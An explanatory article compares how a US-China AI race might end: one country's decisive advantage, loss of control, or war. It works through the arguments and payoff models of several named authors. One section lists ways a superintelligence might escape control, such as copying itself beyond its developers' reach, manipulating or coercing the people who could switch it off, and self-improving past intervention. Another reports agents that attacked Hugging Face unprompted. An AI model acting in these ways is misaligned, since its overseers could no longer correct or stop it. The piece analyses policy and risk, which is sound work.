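# Outcomes of an AI race between countries: one country's decisive advantage or a catastrophe for all

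## The outcomes being compared

In an AI race between countries, each country develops artificial intelligence faster and with fewer precautions than it otherwise would, in order to have the most powerful systems first. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the American think tank Council on Foreign Relations, describes the AI world as currently bipolar.

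Two predictions dominate the debate about how an AI race between countries would end, though many people accept neither. One is that a single country will gain power that no rival can contest. The other is a catastrophe that hurts the winner as well as the losers, either because nobody can control the AI systems any longer or because great powers go to war. The two predictions support opposing policies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes an American debate between advocates of racing, who think the race is inevitable and cooperation may be naive, and critics, who think the technology is so dangerous that countries have to cooperate.

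### What the race is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work at least as well as people. Definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and notes that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved earlier, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

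Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses almost the same definition. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

Companies can survive coming second in ordinary commercial competition. A slower carmaker copies the leader, undercuts it or finds another market, and the leader's advantage shrinks. People who think AI is different usually have a feedback loop in mind. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, and the country with the best AI also has the best means of improving it. A lead of a few months could then widen. The same systems might design weapons, run cyberattacks and direct factories, which would turn a lead in software into a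 military lead. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the loop are arguably visible already, in how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. The later stages are conjecture, but the possibility of them explains why anyone would treat second place as defeat.

Haste also endangers more people in a race between countries than in one between firms. A firm that rushes out a faulty product mostly harms its customers and itself, while a country that rushed out a superintelligence it could not control would harm everyone, including the rival that had been careful.

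People talked about an AI race before they talked about AI leading to world domination. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that a US House committee recommended in 2020 that America win "the AI race", and that technology executives cited China as an argument against regulation in 2023. It was usually unclear whether they meant anything beyond economic competition. That changed in 2024 with two essays, *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

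### A decisive strategic advantage

In the strongest version of the argument, the winning country gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination".

That requires much more than being ahead. Mateusz distinguishes it from being "merely much more powerful" and cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure and still failed to get the political result it wanted. Washington arguably never used most of its strength in those wars, but an advantage is not decisive if the country is unwilling to accept what using it would involve. There are also many possible positions between parity and domination. A country might be sure of winning a war against any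 coalition and still lose a great deal in it, or it might get better terms in every negotiation without being able to dictate them.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a more demanding definition: the ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to hold that position indefinitely. The difference matters when a lead is short. Suppose a country could disarm every rival this year but would lose that ability next year as the others caught up. It would have a decisive advantage by Bostrom's definition. By Patell and Guest's, it would have one only if it could use the year to make its position permanent, which depends heavily on whether its leaders would dare to. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that AI could give anyone such an advantage.

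Economic leadership is different from a decisive advantage. A country can have the largest AI companies, the best chips and the most foreign customers and still be unable to make a nuclear-armed rival obey. Public debate tends to conflate the two. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage", and Mateusz treats both phrases as other names for Bostrom's concept of decisive strategic advantage. That seems a bit hasty for Amodei, whose plan has the leading coalition offering other countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for their support. This sounds more like bargaining from strength than like domination.

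### Losing control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer correct or stop them. If an AI breaks a rule and its operators then shut it down, the incident may be serious, but the operators still have control.

The worry stems from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a system may act well in training and quite differently outside it. It could do harm without being conscious or hostile, for example by using up resources that people need.

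*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways researchers think a superintelligence could escape human control. It might copy itself onto hardware beyond its developers' reach, or manipulate the people who could switch it off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds coercion, and self-improvement past the point where people can intervene. Humans could also lose control gradually, as governments, companies and armies hand one decision after another to AI because their competitors are doing the same, until taking the decisions back is no longer practical.

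### Two questions, and the endings they sort

Most of the outcomes people debate can be classified by whether one country comes to dominate and whether people keep control of the AI.

| | People keep control of the AI | People lose control of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One country comes to dominate | A safe win for that country, which is a safe loss for its rival | A "win" by a country that then loses control |
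| No country comes to dominate | Continued rivalry | Loss of control while the race is still open |

The same outcome can be a safe win for one country and a safe loss for its rival. If China dominates with AI that it controls, for example, that is a safe win for China and a safe loss for America. "Safe" means only that the AI is under control, regardless of how the winner behaves.

Talk of winning tends to leave out the top right cell, in which a country reaches superintelligence first, appears for a while to have won, and then finds that it cannot direct what it has built. Control could also be lost while the race is still close, because one of several competing projects fails or because everyone has gradually handed over too much to AI. The two right-hand cells would hardly differ for the people living through them.

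Great-power war has no cell of its own because it can interrupt the race before either question is answered. A country that is falling behind may attack to stop the leader. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players in Intelligence Rising, a simulation game about AI competition, frequently launched such attacks, which led to bad outcomes even in games where the safety work had gone well. Players risk nothing real, so this is only weak evidence of what countries would do.

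A safe win is the best case for the country that achieves it, but not necessarily for the world or even for that country's own citizens, who might no longer be able to hold their government to account. A safe loss could mean anything from living under another country's rules to what Patell and Guest call trampling, where the winner uses its advantage to endanger the loser's survival.

Losing control of AI seems to be the worst outcome for everyone, though officials may not act as if it were. Hendrycks and colleagues, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. An official who thinks this way considers losing the race nearly as bad as extinction, even if no catastrophe follows, and will risk losing control of AI to avoid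 it.

Neither side of the debate talks much about continued rivalry. It would disappoint a country that hoped to dominate and relieve one that feared domination. Third countries might do fairly well, since two powers competing for partners have some reason to treat them decently. But the category is broad. Mateusz includes in it a technical plateau that still yields useful products, a partial American lead, and a long cold war with proxy wars that might escalate.

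Many foreign policy specialists seem to expect more than one actor to be able to build the most advanced AI. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reported a survey of more than 350 of them. For 2035, 46 percent expected this ability to stay with two or three actors, and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only a tenth placed themselves near the middle of the scale. Because the Council defined concentration as two to three actors, the figures don't show how many respondents expect a single winner.

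### Three doctrines about AI

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and be able to neutralise its opponents' defences easily. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and probably go extinct or be permanently disempowered. The replacement doctrine is a looser family of views. Its adherents expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, perhaps with enormous effects on jobs and growth, but they expect separate states and a recognisable economy to survive.

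Adherents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about what AI can do. Both groups expect AI to speed up AI research dramatically and superintelligence to arrive, quite possibly within years. Both also accept that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would outmanoeuvre any human effort to contain it. They disagree about whether anyone will find a reliable way to control a superintelligence before somebody builds one. Adherents of the replacement doctrine mostly reject the other two groups' premise that AI will soon become powerful enough to overturn the existing order.

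Amadori and colleagues also reproduce some personal estimates of the chance that humanity goes extinct through loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, puts it above 95 percent, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 50, Amodei at 10 to 25 (his figure includes deliberate misuse) and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at zero. The estimates come from a Wikipedia list and from interviews, and are answers to slightly different questions. They are not worth much as measurements, but they do show how widely opinions differ.

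The doctrines work better as labels for positions than for people. Amodei, for instance, urges democracies to stay ahead of China, assigns a substantial probability to catastrophe, and has written an essay that Amadori and colleagues count as an example of the replacement doctrine. The taxonomy also leaves out the fairly natural view, noted by Mateusz, that AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to reliably give one side control of the world.

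### Three questions from *Foreign Affairs*

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, take the position of an American policymaker who does not know which story about AI is true. They pose three questions:

- How far will AI go? It might reach superintelligence, or it might stay "bounded and jagged", meaning superb at some things such as mathematics or coding, weak at others such as judgement, and up against a limit for an extended period.
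- How easily can a rival copy a breakthrough? Copying could happen through espionage, through leaked weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) or through distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one.
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on using and spreading the AI that already exists?

Whether superintelligence is possible, whether copying is easy and whether China is racing are three yes-or-no questions that together give eight possible worlds. A decisive advantage is a serious possibility in only some of them. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, even a narrow lead could be decisive. If China is not racing, the United States would be the sole leader, at least for a time. If copying is easy, whoever gets there first has only a brief lead before others follow. If superintelligence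 is not possible, the stakes are lower, and the United States and China would face a long, hard competition over innovation if both pushed for the frontier.

The answers also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that an American superintelligence would push China into racing "overnight", and they note that American export controls can make catching up harder. They treat loss of control over the AI as a risk to manage within the worlds that contain superintelligence, not as one of their three questions, whereas adherents of the extinction doctrine think everything depends on it. The essay is therefore much more useful for judging whether one country will dominate than whether people will keep control of the AI.

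### The assumptions in dispute

Each forecast depends on assumptions that its supporters often don't state. The assumptions below come from both the case for racing and the case against it.

- AI will reach superintelligence, and soon enough for today's governments to plan around it.
- An early lead will grow, because AI speeds up AI research, faster than copying and theft wear it away.
- The leading country could overpower a rival that has nuclear weapons, at a cost its own leaders would accept.
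- The rival would wait while this happened, and would not attack first.
- Racing makes loss of control more likely than a slower pace would.
- Governments that come to expect a worse catastrophe will show more restraint.
- A country that won safely would leave the rest of the world better off than continued rivalry would.
- The United States and China are both racing for dominance, and each would carry on even if the other stopped.
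- The two countries could not reach an agreement to slow down, or could not check that the other side was keeping it.

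## The case that one country can win, and should try

Most people who want their country to race think losing would be worse than the risks of racing. They generally argue that someone will build powerful AI whatever any one country does, and that the first to have it will gain a large and lasting advantage. They also think that its developers can keep it under control with enough work, and that a rival's victory would be much worse than their own country's. On this view, a country that held back alone wouldn't stop powerful AI from being built and would let its rival gain the advantage.

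The conclusion depends on all of these claims. If the rival would stop too, holding back might work. If the runner-up would catch up within months, finishing first brings little advantage, and if nobody can control the AI, it brings none. The claim about control doesn't have to be certain, though. Someone who thinks control could well fail might still want their own country to go first because they think the rival would be more careless.

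### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case early and unusually completely in *Situational Awareness*, his book-length essay of June 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that if trends in computing power, spending and algorithms continue, AI will be able to do any remote job by about 2027. He argues that the feedback loop in AI research will then produce superintelligence roughly a year later, which will speed up every branch of science and technology and give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

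Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would turn a lead in software into a military lead by squeezing decades of weapons research into a few years. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could open a gap as wide as the one in the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with stealth aircraft, guided bombs and better sensors destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost very few of its own soldiers. Unlike Iraq in 1991, however, China has nuclear weapons.

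A lead is worth little if the rival can steal it, so Aschenbrenner writes at length about security. In his chapter summaries, which BMann Consulting reproduces, he accuses the leading American labs of handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter".

He also calls reliable control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. He considers a healthy lead "decisive for safety". In his view, a country two years ahead could give up part of its lead to get safety right, but a country two months ahead would have no margin and would rush from human-level AI to superintelligence for fear that its rival was doing the same.

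*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected a tighter security response, for example, but Washington has loosened export controls. Dubach also thinks research on deceptive behaviour in AI weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. That is the more damaging finding, because the case for a government-led race depends on AI staying controllable.

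### Amodei's two positions

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity. In the section on geopolitics, he proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and offer a share in AI's benefits to those that joined. As more did, the remaining countries would eventually do better by joining than by competing. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed that year.

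The word "eternal" matters because the American advantage of 1991, though enormous, lasted perhaps two decades. Amodei asks only for a clear lead, possibly a temporary one, and hopes that democracies could make it last. He mainly suggests doing so through the bargain, which would appeal most to governments that care more about growth and medicine than about independence.

By September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet. He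 proposes that companies give outside evaluators permanent access, that companies in democracies jointly limit the pace of progress with their governments' help, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because slowing further could let those projects pull ahead. He therefore also wants to protect the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He aims to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in a text that Sputnik carried as *Anthropic CEO's China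 AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026).

Amodei fears a Chinese lead partly for safety reasons. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid those risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. His colleague Jack Clark (2025) had already told a House committee that Chinese models carry the same risks without the safeguards. But "carefully preventing" is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's essay, which says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, if less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

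Amodei (2026) kept to this position in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks America to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. America can do both if China is delayed by more. If America delayed itself by six months and export controls delayed China by nine, the American lead would grow by three months. But if the controls failed, the lead would shrink by six months.

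### What a lead can buy

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think that a lead gives a country time for safety work. Suppose a country expects to reach superintelligence 12 months before its rival, whose schedule is fixed. It can delay by up to 12 months for testing, alignment research and security without coming second, whereas a 2-month lead would allow a delay of only 2 months.

The usable amount is smaller than that, because a country that uses its whole lead finishes level with its rival. If it insists on finishing 3 months ahead, it can use 9 months of a 12-month lead and none of a 2-month lead. Governments also don't know exactly how far ahead they are. If an estimate of 12 months could be 6 months too high, a cautious government that wants to keep its 3-month margin would use only 3 months.

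A country that is 12 months ahead gets no safety from its lead unless it chooses to use the time for extra precautions. It will probably be most tempted to hold on to its lead near the end of the race, when winning looks closest, which is also when researchers have the most relevant models to study.

It is also unclear who would use the lead to take precautions. The United States as a whole holds the lead over China, but companies make most of the decisions about precautions, and they are racing one another. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then "burn its lead" on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. The United States could be six months ahead of China without any American company feeling able to wait six weeks. This is a good argument for Amodei's proposal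 that companies in democracies coordinate, and he accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

The American lead also looks shorter than the delay Amodei would like. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, so a one-year delay would use up the whole lead about halfway through. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and from copying American models through distillation. That lead would be just long enough for the delay Amodei wants.

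A month of delay would probably shorten America's lead by less than a month, because China's progress depends partly on America's. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't borrow American companies' methods and learn from their models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to borrow. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks America could slow down and stay ahead, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI.

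Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, a month of delay is more useful now than it was then, but he doesn't say how long it will take to solve the alignment problem. A two-year lead might save everyone if the work takes two years, but if it takes ten, the lead would only delay the leader's loss of control by two years.

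### Whether the rival would speed up

Chasing a wide lead might also be self-defeating. If Beijing saw Washington trying to open a gap that China could never close, it would have reason to spend more, steal more and take fewer precautions. America's extra time for safety would then shrink or vanish. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's story of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could make China believe its chance to act was running out, and so bring on the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

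Supporters of a wide lead reply that China is already trying as hard as it can, so an American push wouldn't make it try harder. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that China seeks "run-the-table dominance" and is investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power. In his view it lags meaningfully only in computing power, because it can't make enough advanced chips. Feith (2026) also told senators that computing power was likely to be the decisive factor, and that America and its allies had a substantial advantage in it. If chips are what holds China back, more effort wouldn't produce many more of them soon, and China wouldn't ease off because America showed restraint.

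That is fairly convincing about chips but much less so about effort. A government can invest heavily and still have much in reserve. China could pool its separate companies' chips in a single project, which Parrack treats as a serious objection to his own argument. It could also cut back on testing or put more into espionage and sabotage. Sullivan and Feldman expect that an American superintelligence would push China into racing, which also implies that Beijing has effort to spare. American ambition could therefore still speed China up, even if American restraint might well fail to slow it down. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese competitors, which doesn't make Chhabra wrong but is a reason to want better evidence than his testimony.

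### Domination or leverage

People who agree that their country should stay ahead can want very different things from the lead. Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately use "hegemony" or "crush China" for what Amodei calls an entente. Their goal seems to be an unbeatable position. Others want a lead so that they can negotiate from strength. Anthropic writes that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once an American victory was clearly coming, because he thinks Beijing would then have no better option.

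Domination also requires a larger lead than leverage, because the leader needs a decisive strategic advantage that lasts. Leverage only requires a lead large enough that the rival prefers the deal to continuing the race. A much larger lead could even make a deal harder to reach, since the leader would have less reason to offer anything and the rival would have less reason to trust the offer.

Much also depends on the terms of the deal. In 2024 both Aschenbrenner and Amodei had in mind something like a share of AI's benefits for countries that gave up the contest. The Chinese government might find that hard to distinguish from defeat. Amodei's 2026 proposals are closer to arms control, which would restrain both sides. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but China's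 foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to the same report. He describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express.

Chinese officials would have trouble telling the two aims apart, since both begin with chip controls and an effort to widen the gap. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei urged democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". An official who read that could reasonably doubt that America wanted its lead only for bargaining. A leading country that did want leverage could reduce this doubt by announcing early what it would give up and when. Looser chip controls would be an obvious offer, but Amodei wants coordination with China "while also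 holding the line on export controls".

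## The case that a race ends badly for every country

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the case for racing, including what Aschenbrenner and Amodei think superintelligence could do. They argue that anyone who believes these premises should be afraid to race. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb.

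### The premises of the trap

The argument starts from the premise that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the AI would have to improve military power very quickly. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could keep up with their own projects or intervene while they were still strong enough. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the leading country could not dominate a rival that could still destroy its cities.

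The argument's other premise is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. Scholars of international relations call this defensive realism. A government that didn't understand what superintelligence could do would have no reason to race. And advocates of racing usually say that America must prevent a Chinese victory, not that it should conquer anyone.

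Katzke and Futerman think war is one danger that follows. If China believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. They consider three ways America might avoid this:

- China might not realise what was at stake. But then America would have no Chinese racer to beat.
- America might hide its progress. They think this is unlikely to work, because a rival could monitor the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers.
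- China might hold off because it expected to win. That requires a close race, in which America would have no lead to spend on safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem for the United States. China can keep pace if it steals American research, and it has more reason to attack if it can't. The claim about secrecy is probably the weakest part of this argument, since a government could hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Whether a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival is a separate question.

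Loss of control is another danger. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be much more harmful than losing control of a weaker one. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would also be more likely. To give a country a decisive advantage, the AI would need to be far ahead of every other advanced AI as well as existing armies, which suggests that AI would be improving extremely fast. Methods that controlled one generation might fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. A race would shorten that time further and draw people and money away from safety work.

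They also warn that whoever controlled the AI, whether a company, a project leader or part of the government, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country too. America might therefore lose its democracy even if it won the race, though it had raced to protect that democracy.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version for policy readers, treats the dangers as successive barriers that make winning "nearly impossible". A country would have to finish the race without provoking an attack, then control its AI, then keep its political system intact. How hard this is depends on the chance of clearing each barrier. A country with a 90% chance at each would clear all three 73% of the time, while one with a 50% chance at each would succeed about 13% of the time. The claim that winning is nearly impossible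 therefore needs estimates to support it, and Katzke and Futerman explicitly take no position on how likely loss of control is.

### Higher stakes and worse odds

If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, the value of winning rises along with the harm a disaster would do. Suppose a safe win is worth W, the harm from losing control is L, and the chance of losing control is p. Leaving out war and the chance of coming second, the expected value of racing is (1 − p)W − pL. Multiplying W and L by the same factor multiplies the expected value by that factor, so it stays positive if it was positive before.

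In Katzke and Futerman's model, the government regards extinction and total subjection to a rival as equally bad. They therefore can't easily argue that L grows faster than W on the grounds that extinction is worse than dominating the world is good. Their case depends much more on the claim that a race raises p, which leaves open how much p rises. If racing tripled the chance of losing control from 1% to 3%, a government frightened of its rival might still accept the risk.

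In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling the AI. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about its own survival would build the AI, because building it carries a 10% chance of ruin and holding back carries a 20% chance.

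The example leaves out the war that Katzke and Futerman have just warned about. Suppose there is also a 15% chance that China attacks before the project finishes, and that America considers such a war as bad as the other disasters. America then avoids ruin only if no attack comes (85%) and its control methods work (90%), so the chance of ruin is 23.5% and it should hold back. If the chance of attack were 5%, the chance of ruin would be 14.5%, and it should build. The break-even point is about an 11% chance of attack. These figures are invented, but a fairly ordinary disagreement about Chinese intentions is enough to reverse the advice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the choice formally and likewise concludes that halting development serves a country's own interest only under certain conditions.

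Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back, and if it were more than 10, the country should race whatever its rival did. A lone racer would have less reason to hurry than a country with a competitor close behind.

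### Whose interests count

A state's interests may differ from those of its citizens. People in both countries might be better off if neither raced, but each state might still prefer to be the only one racing, because it also wants power relative to others. To gain a permanent lead, a state might accept a risk of disaster that most of its citizens would refuse.

Katzke and Futerman partly answer this by judging the outcomes from the point of view of a state that wants to survive, rather than humanity's. War and loss of control threaten the state along with its citizens. This is a good answer for a government that mainly wants security, but not for one that wants supremacy. Their premise of defensive realism rules out governments that want supremacy, which is a bigger assumption than it first appears, especially since some American advocates of racing talk openly about dominance.

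The domestic danger is harder to fit into the argument. A state can survive as a dictatorship, and officials who expected to control the AI themselves might even welcome one. The prospect of losing democracy is a strong reason for voters to oppose a race, but it may not deter the people who decide whether to have one. Companies might also press for speed for commercial reasons, regardless of the state's strategic interests.

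Someone who wants AI mainly for economic growth can accept the whole argument and still want AI. If AI made a country ten times richer without disarming anyone, its rivals would have less to fear from it. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. In practice, though, pursuing growth and racing to superintelligence may be hard to tell apart, since both need many of the same chips, data centres and researchers, and China could mistake an economic programme for a military one.

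### Being overtaken, starting a war, losing control

Rendall and colleagues also see three dangers in a race, but their case depends less on a decisive advantage. They list the danger of being overtaken instead of the threat to democracy. At most one country can win, and they see no guarantee that it would be the United States. They also doubt that China is currently racing for superintelligence. If they are right, an American push for superintelligence could provoke a race that the United States then lost. That would be a terrible result even for a government that cared only about staying ahead of China.

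They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack deliberately. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they don't rule out such an attack, and they describe several ways a race could lead to an unplanned war. Military AI would leave people less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. A government that feared its nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable might be quick to fire, even if the fear was unfounded. They also think a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

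War could start by accident in any of these ways without anyone building superintelligence. The danger would remain even if AI never gave any country a decisive military advantage, so this argument against racing is harder to dismiss than Katzke and Futerman's.

On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks difficult. When many groups are trying to build the same dangerous thing, the least careful can decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects were presumably nowhere near the frontier, but America and China might not be the only countries that matter. Rendall and colleagues don't treat catastrophe as certain.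 They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead would give America time for safety. His plan seems to assume that China wouldn't attack while America pulled ahead. It also assumes that America could then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. An election could change that, but the assumptions about China would be just as doubtful under another president.

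### Whether winning would bring the prize

Two of the same researchers examined the dangers of racing in an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). They first grant the main assumptions of the case for racing, then dispute two of them: that controlling AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage, and that other countries are racing.

Advocates of racing seem to imagine a threshold beyond which a country's AI lets it dominate any country whose AI is even one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the gap may matter more. A country with AI at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a country could come first without gaining a decisive advantage.

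Large gaps may also be hard to open. A rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and AI companies' security is far too weak to keep out a determined state. Military strength might depend mostly on how many drones and other weapons a country has, and factories take time to build them. The feedback loop in AI research could open a large gap anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and that a country that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. This makes a decisive win less likely, though they accept it remains possible.

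A country that did win would not necessarily be safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they describe five ways AI could cause one:

- a takeover by misaligned AI;
- deliberate misuse of AI that does what its users want;
- a preventive war;
- a build-up of smaller disruptions until societies collapse;
- a gradual transfer of power to AI by people trying to keep up with their competitors.

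Solving alignment would remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. Preventing the other dangers also requires laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to develop, and some of these dangers could arise long after one country had apparently won. A race could even make technical safety work less useful, because a test that shows a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop, and a country in a race would find it hard to stop.

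Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument by changing the payoffs in a game between two countries. A higher number means a better outcome for that country, and only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | This country races alone | Both race | This country holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
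| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Counting the dangers doesn't change that. A race between the two countries becomes worse, but it is still better than being left behind, and racing alone is still better than mutual restraint. Doubt about the decisive advantage makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint, and the benefits of cooperation then turn the game into a trust dilemma. The conclusion therefore depends more on doubt about the decisive advantage and on the hoped-for benefits of cooperation than on the catastrophes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe at length.

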